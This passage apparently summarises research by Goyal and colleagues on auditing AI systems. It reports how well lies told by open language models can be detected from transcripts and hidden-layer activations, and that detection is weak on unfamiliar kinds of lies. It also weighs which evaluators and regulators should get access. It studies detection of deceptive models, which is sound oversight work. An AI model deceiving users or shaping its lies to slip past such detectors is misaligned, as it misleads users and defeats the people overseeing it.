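The third test involved detecting lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 example transcripts and no activations from hidden layers. With activations from one hidden layer, it was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing for most of the models. A developer could therefore give evaluators one layer of activations instead of the whole model and reveal fewer secrets.

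But that trade-off applies only to the kinds of lies the auditor has trained on. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUC was 0.99 for familiar lies and 0.67 for new kinds, and in some cases more access made the results worse. A regulator that specified access in advance would need to revise the requirement as evaluators learned which failures to look for. Goyal and colleagues also describe a choice between a few evaluators embedded in companies, who see a lot, and many outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. Outside auditors would usually be enough for a lender's fairness audit, but a regulator would probably need both to find out whether a frontier model is deceiving its users.
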